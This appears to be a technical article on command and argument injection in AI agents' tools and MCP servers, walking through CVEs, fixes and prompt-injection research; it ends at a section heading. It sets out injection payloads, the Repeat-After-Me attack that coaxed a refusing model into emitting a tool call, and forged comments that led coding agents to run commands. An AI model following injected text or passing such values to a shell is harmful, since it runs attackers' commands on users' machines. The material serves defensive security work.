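# Command injection and unsafe subprocess calls in the tools of AI agents

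## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and what counts as a vulnerability?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so the agent needs tools to read a file, query a database or run a program. Tools are functions that a developer writes and the software runs when the model calls them. Many of them pass a value from the model, such as a file name or a search term, to the operating system. If a function does this unsafely, someone who can influence the model can make the machine do things the developer never intended. The best-known flaw of this kind is command injection, in which the system interprets part of the value as a command.

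People often claim that command injection and closely related flaws make up most of the publicly recorded vulnerabilities in agent software. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how tool calls work and how vulnerabilities get recorded.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in San Francisco. The developer has already given the agent a weather tool and described it for the model. The description consists of a name, a sentence of plain text and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the introduction to a common standard for agents' tools, contains an example that, shortened and reworded, looks like this:

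```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
  "description": "Report the weather in a given place right now",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "units": { "enum": ["metric", "imperial", "kelvin"] },
      "location": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The schema restricts `units` to three values. It accepts any string at all as a `location`.

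The definition reaches the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) out of the tool definitions, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same practice. With the definitions and the question in front of it, the model writes a structured request:

```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
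  "arguments": { "location": "San Francisco", "units": "imperial" }
}
```

So far nothing has happened outside the model. The orchestrator, which is the software around the model, parses the request, looks up the named function and runs it with the given arguments. The function's code is called the tool implementation. It might contact a weather service over the network and return a line reporting 68°F and some cloud. The orchestrator adds this line to the conversation, and the model either answers the user or requests another tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process as a loop that continues as long as the model's replies end in a tool request.

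The model never sees the tool's code. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives only the schema and the result, so it can't check whether a function handles a strange location safely. Tool descriptions rarely provide this information. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 GitHub projects. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included a security restriction or guidance against misuse.

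Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but it says that in the vast majority of tool use, the model calls functions that customers have written and run themselves. A flaw in a tool is therefore usually in software that the AI company did not write.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP divides the tool-calling loop between separate programs. An MCP server offers tools, and the AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, creates one MCP client for each server it connects to. The client requests the server's list of tools with a `tools/list` message, and the application gives their definitions to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with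 the tool's name and arguments. The server then runs the code and returns the result.

Some servers run on a company's machines and serve many clients over the internet. Others run on the user's computer, where the application launches them like any other program. A local server typically has access to the user's files and credentials, so a flaw in it can expose them.

The current version of the protocol, from July 2026, dropped the opening handshake and sessions, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool call still consists of a name and a set of arguments.

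The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. But a badly written server that doesn't validate its inputs can still exchange correct MCP messages. Shi and colleagues conclude that existing agents in practice leave the defence to the model.

Agents can also have tools without MCP. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement of model, orchestrator and tool in general terms, and tested six agent frameworks: LangGraph, Microsoft's MAF, Google's ADK, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI. In all six, model output in the right format was enough for the orchestrator to run the tool.

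### Processes, subprocess calls and the shell

A process is a running program. A subprocess call is an instruction that makes one process start another. For example, a developer writing a tool to manage source code will usually have it run the existing program Git rather than rebuild Git's functions. According to its documentation, Python's standard *subprocess* module starts new processes, connects to their input and output, and obtains their exit codes. The new process normally has the same permissions as the one that started it.

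A developer can run a program by passing its name and arguments as separate items, or by passing a single line of text to a shell, the program that interprets what a person types into a terminal. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, the shell breaks the line into words and operators, parses these into commands, replaces certain words with other text, and executes the result (The Open Group, 2024).

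The operators let a person at a keyboard combine small programs in one line. A semicolon separates two commands, a vertical bar feeds the output of one program into the next, and a command inside `$( )` is replaced by its output. The shell gives these characters their special meaning unless they are quoted, which means marked as plain text. The standard's list of characters that always need quoting also includes the ampersand, the angle brackets, the backslash, both kinds of quotation mark and the space.

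Trouble starts when a program assembles the line from parts. Take a tool that counts the lines in a file. The model supplies the file name, and the code joins it to the text `wc -l`, the command for counting lines. For the name `notes.txt` the shell receives:

```sh
wc -l notes.txt
```

For the name `notes.txt; echo hello` it receives:

```sh
wc -l notes.txt; echo hello
```

The shell now runs two commands. The text doesn't mark where the developer's part ends and the model's part begins, so the shell can't treat the second half as part of an odd file name. The extra command here only prints a word, but any other command in its place would also run with the tool's permissions. The schema doesn't prevent this, because both names are valid strings.

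*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) defines command injection as untrusted input that ends up in an operating-system command, where the system interprets it as part of the command instead of as plain data. Command injection is decades older than AI agents. Python's documentation gained a warning about it in November 2010, with a link to Wikipedia's entry on the subject.

### Sinks and taint-style vulnerabilities

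Starting a program, opening a file, querying a database and fetching a web address are all examples of sinks, sensitive operations that untrusted data should not control. Security analysts call data from outside "tainted" and follow it through the code as the program copies it, splits it or joins it to other text. If tainted data reaches a sink without an adequate check, the program has a taint-style vulnerability. Examples include command injection, path traversal, where a file name leads outside the folder a program was meant to stay in, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), where a program fetches an address its caller should not be able to reach.

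Shi and colleagues illustrate the idea with Markdownify, an MCP server with a tool that turns web pages into plain formatted text. The tool's description reads "Convert a webpage to markdown", and its schema specifies one string, the page's address. The description was accurate, but the code checked only that the address was not empty before fetching it. A call could therefore make the server fetch pages on its own machine that outsiders could not otherwise reach. A contributor later added checks that reject private addresses and anything other than ordinary web links.

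Ananto and colleagues argue that a value from the agent's own model must count as untrusted. The orchestrator checks at most that a call has the right form, and anyone who can influence what the model reads, for example through a web page, may be able to influence the arguments. A schema-valid argument is therefore no safer than text that a stranger types into a website form.

Sinks are common in tools. Shi and colleagues classified the tools they collected and found that 14.8% access the web, 7.1% access a database, 6.1% access files and 5.0% execute commands in a terminal, about a third in total. The true share is probably higher, because they classified tools by their descriptions, and a tool whose description mentions only converting documents may well start another program to do it.

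### How a vulnerability enters the public record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier made of a year and a number, such as CVE-2025-5276 for the flaw in Markdownify. CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers. They include software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also give the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor, the first opportunity to assign an identifier. There is some dispute over how the authorities apply these rules to prompts and tool descriptions.

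A CVE identifies one flaw in one product, and a Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) number identifies the type of flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) classifies the flaws in its collection of MCP vulnerabilities as CWE-22 for path traversal, CWE-94 for remote code execution, and either CWE-77 or CWE-78 for command injection. CWE-77 covers commands in general and CWE-78 covers operating-system commands specifically, so a count of command injections has to include both.

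Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how many people use the product, so a hobby project with few users can receive a 9.8.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists all CVEs in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For years it aimed to add details to every one, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 NIST has added details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). It also no longer routinely scores CVEs that the numbering authority has already scored. Recent records for agent software may therefore contain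 little beyond what the numbering authority wrote, and their scores come from many different organizations.

Projects and vendors also publish security advisories, which describe a vulnerability and usually list the version that fixes it. Not every advisory has a CVE, and some flaws have neither an advisory nor a CVE. Shi and colleagues searched the NVD in February 2026 and found 35 vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers. They then read the public issue trackers of their 100 projects and found another 18 valid reports, about a third of the final 53.

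### Tool code and model-facing text

All the flaws described so far are in the tool implementation. An agent also has model-facing text, which is everything the model reads: prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved pages and tool results. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this text for the model to follow.

Several researchers draw a similar line. *Exposed by Design* (2026) sorts the weaknesses of MCP servers into ten classes. It separates those that exploit the natural language of tool declarations and outputs from those in which a server follows the protocol correctly but passes arguments unsafely to the systems behind it. He et al. distinguish AI-level threats from software-level flaws, and note that an attacker can exploit many server bugs without any language model, by sending the server a call directly.

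Real attacks often combine prompt injection with command injection. In aws-mcp-server, a tool for managing Amazon's cloud services, injected text could lead the model to write a harmful call, and the server would then run the harmful part as a command (CVE-2025-5277). *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* locates the command injection in the server because the server turned data into a command. A tally of CVEs by type would count this case as a flaw in tool code, although an attacker who went through the model would also need prompt injection.

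A tool's schema and its results each belong to both the implementation and the model-facing text. The model reads the schema as text, but a server can also enforce it in code. A tool result is the output of code and becomes model-facing text once the orchestrator passes it to the model. A flaw in either can be classified by its fix. The flaw is in the implementation if a developer has to change what the function does with a value, and in the model-facing text if the fix is to reword a description or keep a passage away from the model.

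## How can a web page or a bug report decide what a tool runs?

An attacker without access to an agent can often influence its tool arguments by writing text that the agent will later read. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) lists a README file, a GitHub issue and a compromised web page as places to leave such text. The text can then reach a shell through the ordinary steps of a tool call.

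### From a bug report to the shell

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source program and uses an agent to go through the bug reports that strangers file. The agent has one tool for reading the reports and another for checking whether a host name, such as `example.com`, has a network address. The code of the second tool looks like this:

```python
import subprocess

def lookup_host(host: str) -> str:
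    """Look up the network address of a host name."""
    command = "nslookup " + host
    result = subprocess.run(
        command,
        shell=True,
        capture_output=True,
        text=True,
    )
    return result.stdout
```

The standard program `nslookup` finds a host name's address. The function joins the model's value to the program's name, and `shell=True` makes Python pass the whole line to a shell. Python then returns the output.

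Someone reports that the developer's program can't connect to `example.com`. The developer asks the agent to investigate, the model calls `lookup_host` with that name, and the shell receives:

```sh
nslookup example.com
```

The shell splits the line at the space, finds the program `nslookup` and starts it with one argument. The program prints an address, which goes back to the model.

A second report gives the host name as `example.com; echo INJECTED`. If the model copies this value into its call, the shell receives:

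```sh
nslookup example.com; echo INJECTED
```

As in the line-counting example, the semicolon separates two commands. The shell runs `nslookup` and, when it finishes, runs `echo`, which prints INJECTED. The function returns both outputs as one string, so the model receives an address followed by an extra word. No check inside `nslookup` could have helped, because the shell never passed it the semicolon or anything after it.

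Other values run an extra command without leaving a trace in the output. Given `$(echo example.com)`, the shell first runs `echo example.com`, puts its output into the line, and then runs `nslookup example.com`, which prints the same result as an ordinary lookup.

By this point the attacker's text has passed through the whole agent. The first tool returned the bug report, and the orchestrator added it to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it writes its next output. The model wrote a tool call that contained part of the report. The orchestrator recognised the call and passed its argument to `lookup_host`, which passed it to the shell, the sink. Of the 53 recorded flaws in MCP servers that Shi and colleagues collected, 40 take effect when a model or another client calls a tool, and the other 13 while the server is registering its tools.

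Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide an agent's context into instructions, which come from the developer and the user, and agent data, such as emails, web pages and tool results. Conventional software keeps code and data strictly apart, but a model receives instructions and data together, with no enforced boundary between them. It may therefore follow a sentence that an outsider wrote in a bug report as if the user had written it.

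The second bug report might not need an instruction. If the developer asks the agent to check the host in the report, copying the host name is part of the task, so the attacker only has to supply a strange one.

Choi and colleagues also studied attacks that disguise data as something more trustworthy. In one, a stranger commented on a GitHub issue and imitated the format of the surrounding data, so that a project maintainer appeared to have written part of the comment. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the attacker's commands. Escaping, the usual way to mark a quotation mark or bracket as plain text, doesn't reliably prevent this. Unlike a conventional parser, which follows exact rules about such characters, a model may take an escaped quotation mark for the end of a field.

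### Why a valid schema doesn't help

The schema for `lookup_host` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["host"],
  "properties": {
    "host": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The host name to look up"
    }
  }
}
```

As with the file names in the line-counting example, both `example.com` and `example.com; echo INJECTED` are valid. The model can read in the description that a host name belongs here, but a program that validates the call checks only the type. Ananto and colleagues point out that a database query and a web address can both have the type "string" but need different security checks.

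The developer could add a pattern to the schema that allows only letters, digits, dots and hyphens. This would exclude the semicolon, as long as some software enforces the pattern. But many arguments can't be restricted this narrowly. A tool that searches source code has to accept semicolons, quotation marks and dollar signs, because source code contains them. Whether such a value is safe depends on what the function does with it.

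### The Repeat-After-Me attack

Ananto and colleagues demonstrated an attack, Repeat-After-Me, that turns text directly into a tool call. The attacker writes a complete call, including the arguments, in the format that the orchestrator recognises, and asks the model to repeat it word for word. The model handles this as a request to copy text, but the orchestrator finds a tool call in the output and runs it.

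Their published transcript uses the LangGraph framework with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The agent had two dummy tools that only returned a fixed list, one of them named `launch_missiles`, and its system prompt included an instruction to decline dangerous requests. The model refused the first request but printed the call in its refusal. LangGraph treated this as ordinary text and ran nothing. The researchers then described the request as hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text. The model produced a structured call with the exact argument they had written, a distance of 500, and LangGraph ran it immediately. The model refused again only after the tool had returned its result.

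The researchers got the same result in the other five frameworks they tested. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable and the researchers typed the request themselves as the user. It is stronger evidence about the orchestrators, because none of the six blocked the call for having arguments that came straight from an attacker. Ananto and colleagues reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers.

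Text from a third party can determine a tool call's arguments just as precisely. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which a tool result contains an attacker's text. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply leads the model to record a blood pressure and a heart rate in an unrelated health tracker. An attack succeeded only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with exactly the attacker's numbers and almost identical strings. The strongest attacker succeeded in at least 34 of the 100 scenarios against each of the seven models tested.

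### Three kinds of caller

A hostile argument can come from a user, from a third party through prompt injection, or from a program that calls the tool over a network without going through a model.

A user who exploits `lookup_host` on their own computer gains little, because they could type the same command into a terminal. The flaw is far more serious if a company runs the agent for its customers, because a customer could then run commands on the company's machine. Kurakin and colleagues classify a user's attempt to get around a model's safeguards as a jailbreak rather than prompt injection. Shi and colleagues tested attacks through the user's prompt on real flaws in 45 MCP servers. They wrote 792 malicious prompts, using known jailbreak techniques to vary the wording, and 56.6% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without added defences.

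A third party can't address the agent directly, so they need a tool that fetches their text and a model that acts on it. The user doesn't have to do anything unusual. Kennedy describes a command injection vulnerability in the Framelink server for Figma, a design program. An attacker could hide instructions in a design file or a comment, and a coding assistant that read them could call the vulnerable tool with a value the attacker chose. The command in that value would then run on the victim's machine.

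A network client can send its own `tools/call` message to any server that accepts its connection, so a company that puts an MCP server on the internet without a login exposes every unsafe function in it. Even a server on a personal computer may be reachable through DNS rebinding, in which the host name of a malicious website first points to the attacker's machine and later to the visitor's own, so the browser lets the page send requests to a local program. According to Kennedy, DNS rebinding offered a second route to the flaw in the Figma server. The victim only had to visit a website, and the AI assistant was not involved.

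Any of these callers could exploit `lookup_host`, because the function receives the same string in each case. They could also exploit path traversal and SSRF flaws if they can choose the file name or the address. A missing login check mainly helps the network client. Other attacks, such as a hidden instruction in a tool description or a forged comment from a maintainer, work only through a model and have no effect on a client that calls the function directly.

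### Would a well-trained model refuse?

A well-trained model might decline to look up `example.com; echo INJECTED` because it is not a host name. Models have become much better at resisting attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 had improved more in resisting prompt injection than in its other tests of agent safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

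Attacks through tools remain harder to stop than attacks by the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results. An attacker who can file any number of bug reports needs only one to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, 20 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and the Gray Swan figure of 2.0% already allows for 15 attempts.

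Results also differ widely between tests. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano, so age alone didn't explain the differences between models, though some were much older.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's models more intensively. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each scenario, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, and in 66 when they had all 320. Yet attacks that people had written in Gray Swan's public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts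 in every scenario.

These figures don't directly measure the risk to `lookup_host`. The researchers switched off the defences Google places around its models, and the agents received a score after every attempt, which someone filing a bug report normally wouldn't. They also chose harmless tool calls as the attackers' goals, so that a model couldn't resist merely by recognising danger. A shell command inside a host name may look more suspicious than a heart rate. But an attacker can rehearse against their own copy of an agent before posting anything, and many damaging calls look harmless on their own.

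Defences against injected instructions may also miss false data. Choi and colleagues tested advanced agent defences under which injected instructions succeeded only 0.0% to 0.7% of the time. Attacks that used false data presented as trusted succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the same kind of defence. The model still carries out the user's task in these attacks, so a defence that looks for foreign instructions may find none.

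Relying on the model to refuse can also fail when the request is reasonable. Suppose a user wants to find every place in a project where the text `$(date)` appears. A search tool that builds its command line the same way as `lookup_host` would run the `date` command and never search for that text. No attacker is involved, and the model can't detect that this function mishandles dollar signs.

A refusal prevents at most one call in one conversation. It can't protect a tool from a network client, and the developer of an MCP server usually can't choose which model will call it. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only one of the 100 scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues tested. A refusal also stops a tool only if the model doesn't write the call. In the Repeat-After-Me transcript, the model's last refusal came after the tool had already run.

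These limits support Ananto and colleagues' position that arguments must remain untrusted when the tool runs. Because nothing in a call authenticates its arguments, Ananto and colleagues assume a hostile value and leave for later how an attacker would deliver it. Kennedy gives developers similar advice, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should probably not rely only on training the model. Shi and colleagues rely more on the model, rewriting tool descriptions to make it more cautious, but a network client can ignore a description.

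Testing a tool only through a model can hide a flaw for the same reason. VIPER-MCP, a system that looks for unsafe data flows and then has an AI agent try to exploit them, found a suspicious path in a server named directus-mcp. Its agent called the tool with an ordinary public web address, so it did not confirm a flaw. Ananto and colleagues' program, ToFu, sent hostile values directly to the function and found a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw.

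### Tools that are meant to run any command

Many coding agents have a tool meant to run any command the model supplies. If the model passes `echo INJECTED` to such a tool, the shell prints the word and the tool has worked as intended. If `lookup_host` runs the same command, it has a flaw, because it is only meant to look up host names.

Automated tests don't always make this distinction. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in four servers where ToFu reported nothing, and in all four the tool runs code or commands from its caller. One of them executes AppleScript, a scripting language for Apple computers. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to read a system file, and the component that judges results accepted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the argument is supposed to contain code. ToFu's classification is more useful to a developer, who could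 not block the caller's code without removing the AppleScript tool's function.

That doesn't make the tool safe. If the agent already has a tool that runs any command, an attacker who gains control of the model doesn't need a flaw in the code. Safety then depends on who may call the tool, which account it uses, which files that account can reach, and whether a person must approve the command first. Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents in this way with a forged maintainer comment. Better argument quoting would not have prevented the attack, because running commands is part of a coding agent's job.

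Some tools allow more than `lookup_host` but less than a general-purpose shell. One might run only Git commands, and another might run any command except those on a list of forbidden programs. If a caller can pass `git status; echo INJECTED` to the Git tool and get `INJECTED` back in the output, the tool has an injection flaw, even though it is meant to run commands. ToFu includes a separate check for inputs that bypass a list of blocked commands, and classifies it under CWE-78, along with other operating-system command injections.

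## Which ways of starting a program are unsafe?

The `lookup_host` tool is unsafe because it builds a line of text for a shell to run. Removing the shell doesn't always solve the problem, because the program the tool starts also interprets its arguments and may read settings from the folder it runs in. Six mistakes recur in published flaws in agent software, and they need different fixes.

### A command string handed to a shell

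The command injection flaw in the Framelink server for Figma (CVE-2025-53967) was in a function that downloads data. According to Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*, the function first requested an address with JavaScript's standard `fetch`. If the request failed, for example because a company's proxy blocked it, the function ran the download program `curl` instead. Simplified, that line of code was:

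```js
exec(`curl -L ${headers} "${url}"`);
```

Here `exec` is a function of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and it passes the whole line to a shell. Part of the address is the tool argument `fileKey`, which identifies a design. If the model sets it to `$(echo hello)`, and leaving out the headers, the shell receives:

```sh
curl -L "https://api.figma.com/v1/files/$(echo hello)"
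```

Double quotes make the shell treat a space or a semicolon as plain text, but the shell still runs any command inside `$( )`, so it runs `echo hello` before it starts `curl`. A value can also contain its own quotation mark, which ends the quoted part early. Imperva's demonstration put one in an image identifier to make the server create an empty file.

The faulty line ran only after a failed request, so a developer who tested the tool with real designs on a working network would never have reached it. An attacker can reach it easily because Figma has no design with a key like `$(echo hello)`, so the request fails. In the test that OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025) reproduces from GitHub's advisory, the first request failed with a "not found" error, and the server then ran `curl` with the injected command in the URL.

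The advisory recommends `execFile`, a Node.js function that takes the program and its arguments separately:

```js
execFile("curl", ["-L", ...headers, url]);
```

The operating system now starts `curl` directly and gives it each item of the list unchanged, so `$(echo hello)` is only a strange piece of an address. The same repair works for the Python code of `lookup_host`:

```python
result = subprocess.run(
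    ["nslookup", host],
    capture_output=True,
    text=True,
)
```

Given `example.com; echo INJECTED`, `nslookup` looks for a host with that entire name and fails.

Framelink was fully fixed about ten weeks after the details of the flaw became public. Imperva sent the maintainers its full report on 16 July 2025, and six days later a public pull request (a proposed change to the code) exposed the details. A partial fix followed in August, and the complete one arrived on 29 September in version 0.6.3. Until then, the server also accepted connections from every network the computer was on, because the code that opened the connection didn't name a host. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi could call the tool directly. The function also has a second identifier, CVE-2025-15061. GCVE's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* links it to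 the same vendor advisory, so a count of CVEs can include this function twice.

The server ios-simulator-mcp made the same mistake in ordinary code that ran on every call (CVE-2025-52573). It lets an agent operate a simulated iPhone, and its `ui_tap` tool taps a point on the screen. CIRCL's *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025) contains the vulnerable code, which in shortened form looks like this:

```js
exec(`idb ui tap --udid ${udid} --duration ${duration} ${x} ${y}`);
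```

The program `idb` controls the simulator, `udid` identifies the device, and `duration` is the length of the tap. Suppose the model calls the tool to tap the point 50, 80 and gives the duration as `1; echo hello`. The shell runs `idb` without the coordinates, then passes them to `echo`, which prints `hello 50 80`.

The advisory lists all four arguments as open to injection, but the schema accepts only numbers for `x` and `y`, so a server that enforces its schema would reject a semicolon there. The two string arguments were the dangerous ones. One of them is a duration, and the developer could have prevented injection through it by declaring it as a number.

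Version 1.3.3 fixed the flaw. The server's repaired source code, which the MCP directory Glama publishes, now makes the call roughly like this:

```js
execFile("idb", [
  "ui", "tap",
  "--udid", udid,
  "--duration", duration,
  "--", String(x), String(y),
], { shell: false });
```

The developer also added schema patterns that allow only digits and a decimal point in a duration and require the usual groups of hexadecimal digits in a device identifier. The same server's `ui_type` tool enters text on the simulated phone. Like a tool that searches source code, it has to accept semicolons and dollar signs, so its safety depends on how the code starts `idb`.

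Passing arguments as a list is not always safe on Windows. Python's documentation warns that Windows may still run a batch file (a script whose name ends in `.bat` or `.cmd`) through a shell. Many common developer tools start from such a script on Windows, so a call that is safe on a Mac may not be safe there.

### A value that the program reads as an option

The double hyphen in the repaired `ui_tap` call addresses a different problem, in which `idb` mistakes a value for an option. Most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, which changes what the program does. Many of them treat a bare `--` as the end of the options. The mistake could happen without an attacker, since a coordinate of `-5` also starts with a hyphen. A comment in the ios-simulator-mcp code wrongly attributes the mistake to the shell, which this call doesn't use.

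The repaired `lookup_host` is still vulnerable to argument injection. If the model supplies `-version` as the host, the common BIND edition of `nslookup` treats it as an option, printing its version number and looking up nothing. This is harmless here, but some programs have options that write files or start other programs.

Git has many such options, and Anthropic's own mcp-server-git exposed some of them (CVE-2025-68144). Anthropic published this server as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to follow. Its `git_diff` tool compares the working files with a chosen version of a project. The central call was, in simplified form:

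```python
repo.git.diff(target)
```

The model should supply the name of a version as `target`, such as `main`. If it supplies `--output=/tmp/example.txt`, Git runs this command:

```sh
git diff --output=/tmp/example.txt
```

Git now overwrites that file with the comparison. An attacker who chose a different path could destroy any file the server can write to.

He and colleagues describe this case as shell injection and rate the flaw as critical. Their sample value puts a semicolon and a second command after `--output=`, and they write that the server ran it. The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), contradicts both the description and the rating. It classifies the flaw as argument injection (CWE-88) that can overwrite files, doesn't mention a shell, and gives a medium severity score of 6.3.

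The code supports the official record. The line that Kennedy reproduces passes the model's value as a separate argument to GitPython, a library that starts Git without a shell unless the developer requests one. If the server had received the sample value from He and colleagues, Git would have treated everything after `--output=` as a file name, and the second command would not have run.

The difference matters because the usual fixes for shell injection don't help here. mcp-server-git already avoided the shell and used library functions, as He et al. recommend. Quoting wouldn't have helped either. Python's `shlex.quote`, which makes a value safe to place in a shell command, returns `--output=/tmp/example.txt` unchanged, because none of its characters has a special meaning in the shell.

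A double hyphen is also the wrong repair for this tool. In `git diff`, what follows `--` is a file path, so Git would look for a file named `main` instead of a version named `main`. Anthropic's developers checked the value itself. In simplified form, the repaired code is:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise ValueError("not a version name")
repo.rev_parse(target)
repo.git.diff(target)
```

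The first check rejects anything that looks like an option. The second, `rev_parse`, checks that the project has a version of that name and fails if it doesn't. The repair also covered `git_checkout`, which had the same flaw. MITRE's record lists 2025.12.17 as the first safe release, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated three days after the record appeared, lists 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice. The server had two other flaws, both in how it limited access to folders.

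### A web address opened through the system shell

The first two mistakes involve values that a model passes to a tool. An MCP client also receives data from the server, and it may use that data to start a program before the model has called any tool.

This happened in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514). Many AI applications could once connect only to MCP servers on the user's own computer, and mcp-remote passed their messages on to servers elsewhere. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how the flaw arises during sign-in. When mcp-remote connects to a server, the server can require the user to sign in and supply the address of the sign-in page, which mcp-remote then opens in the user's browser.

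To open the browser, mcp-remote used a popular JavaScript package called `open`. On Windows, this package put the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell. A malicious server could supply an address that produced this command:

```powershell
Start "https://www.example$(calc.exe).com/"
```

Like a Unix shell, PowerShell runs anything inside `$( )`, even within double quotes, so the Windows calculator opens. The package encoded the command before passing it to PowerShell, but this offered no protection because PowerShell decodes the text before interpreting it.

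JFrog initially couldn't give the injected program any arguments, because web addresses can't contain spaces and the software that handled the address replaced each one with `%20`. The researchers then found that the software left spaces alone if the address had an invented scheme (the part before the colon, normally `https`), which let them run any command. A check like this one, which exists for another purpose, is a poor defence.

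The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.6. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. The victim had to connect to a malicious server, or to a legitimate one over an unencrypted connection that an attacker on the local network could alter. On macOS and Linux, `open` started the browser without a shell, so `$( )` had no effect. But a server could start a program already on the user's computer by sending a `file:` address that pointed to it.

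Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) reports that many MCP clients didn't check the sign-in address, and that its researchers could run programs on users' computers through Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes an almost identical flaw that later appeared in OpenCode, a coding agent from the company Anomaly. OpenCode used the same package, `open`. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a command-injection risk in 2023, and version 11 fixed it, but OpenCode had stayed on an older version. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed control of a remote server that the developer had added, and the developer had to start the sign-in.

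Checking that the address begins with `http` or `https` wouldn't have stopped this attack, because `$( )` works just as well in an ordinary HTTPS address. The check is still useful against `file:` addresses. A client therefore needs both the check and a way of opening the browser that avoids the shell. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* considers the functions in many languages' standard libraries generally safe for this, and gives Python's `webbrowser` as an example:

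```python
import webbrowser
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

def open_sign_in_page(address: str) -> None:
    if urlsplit(address).scheme != "https":
        raise ValueError("expected an https address")
    webbrowser.open(address)
```

Anomaly fixed OpenCode on 28 September 2026, in version 1.18.33, about a month after the security firm Pillar Security reported the flaw. It described the change as tidying the code that opens the browser, and didn't request a CVE or publish an advisory. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports Pillar's warning that this left users unaware of the risk. Security scanners check installed software against lists of known vulnerabilities, so they won't flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32.

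Anomaly's reason was that its security policy places MCP servers configured by the user outside its trust boundary. This is reasonable for a local server, which can already run any program on the user's machine. It is much less convincing for a remote server, because a developer who connects to one expects it to answer requests and hasn't agreed to let it run programs on their machine. The maintainer of mcp-remote fixed an almost identical flaw that did receive a CVE.

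### A trusted program inside an untrusted folder

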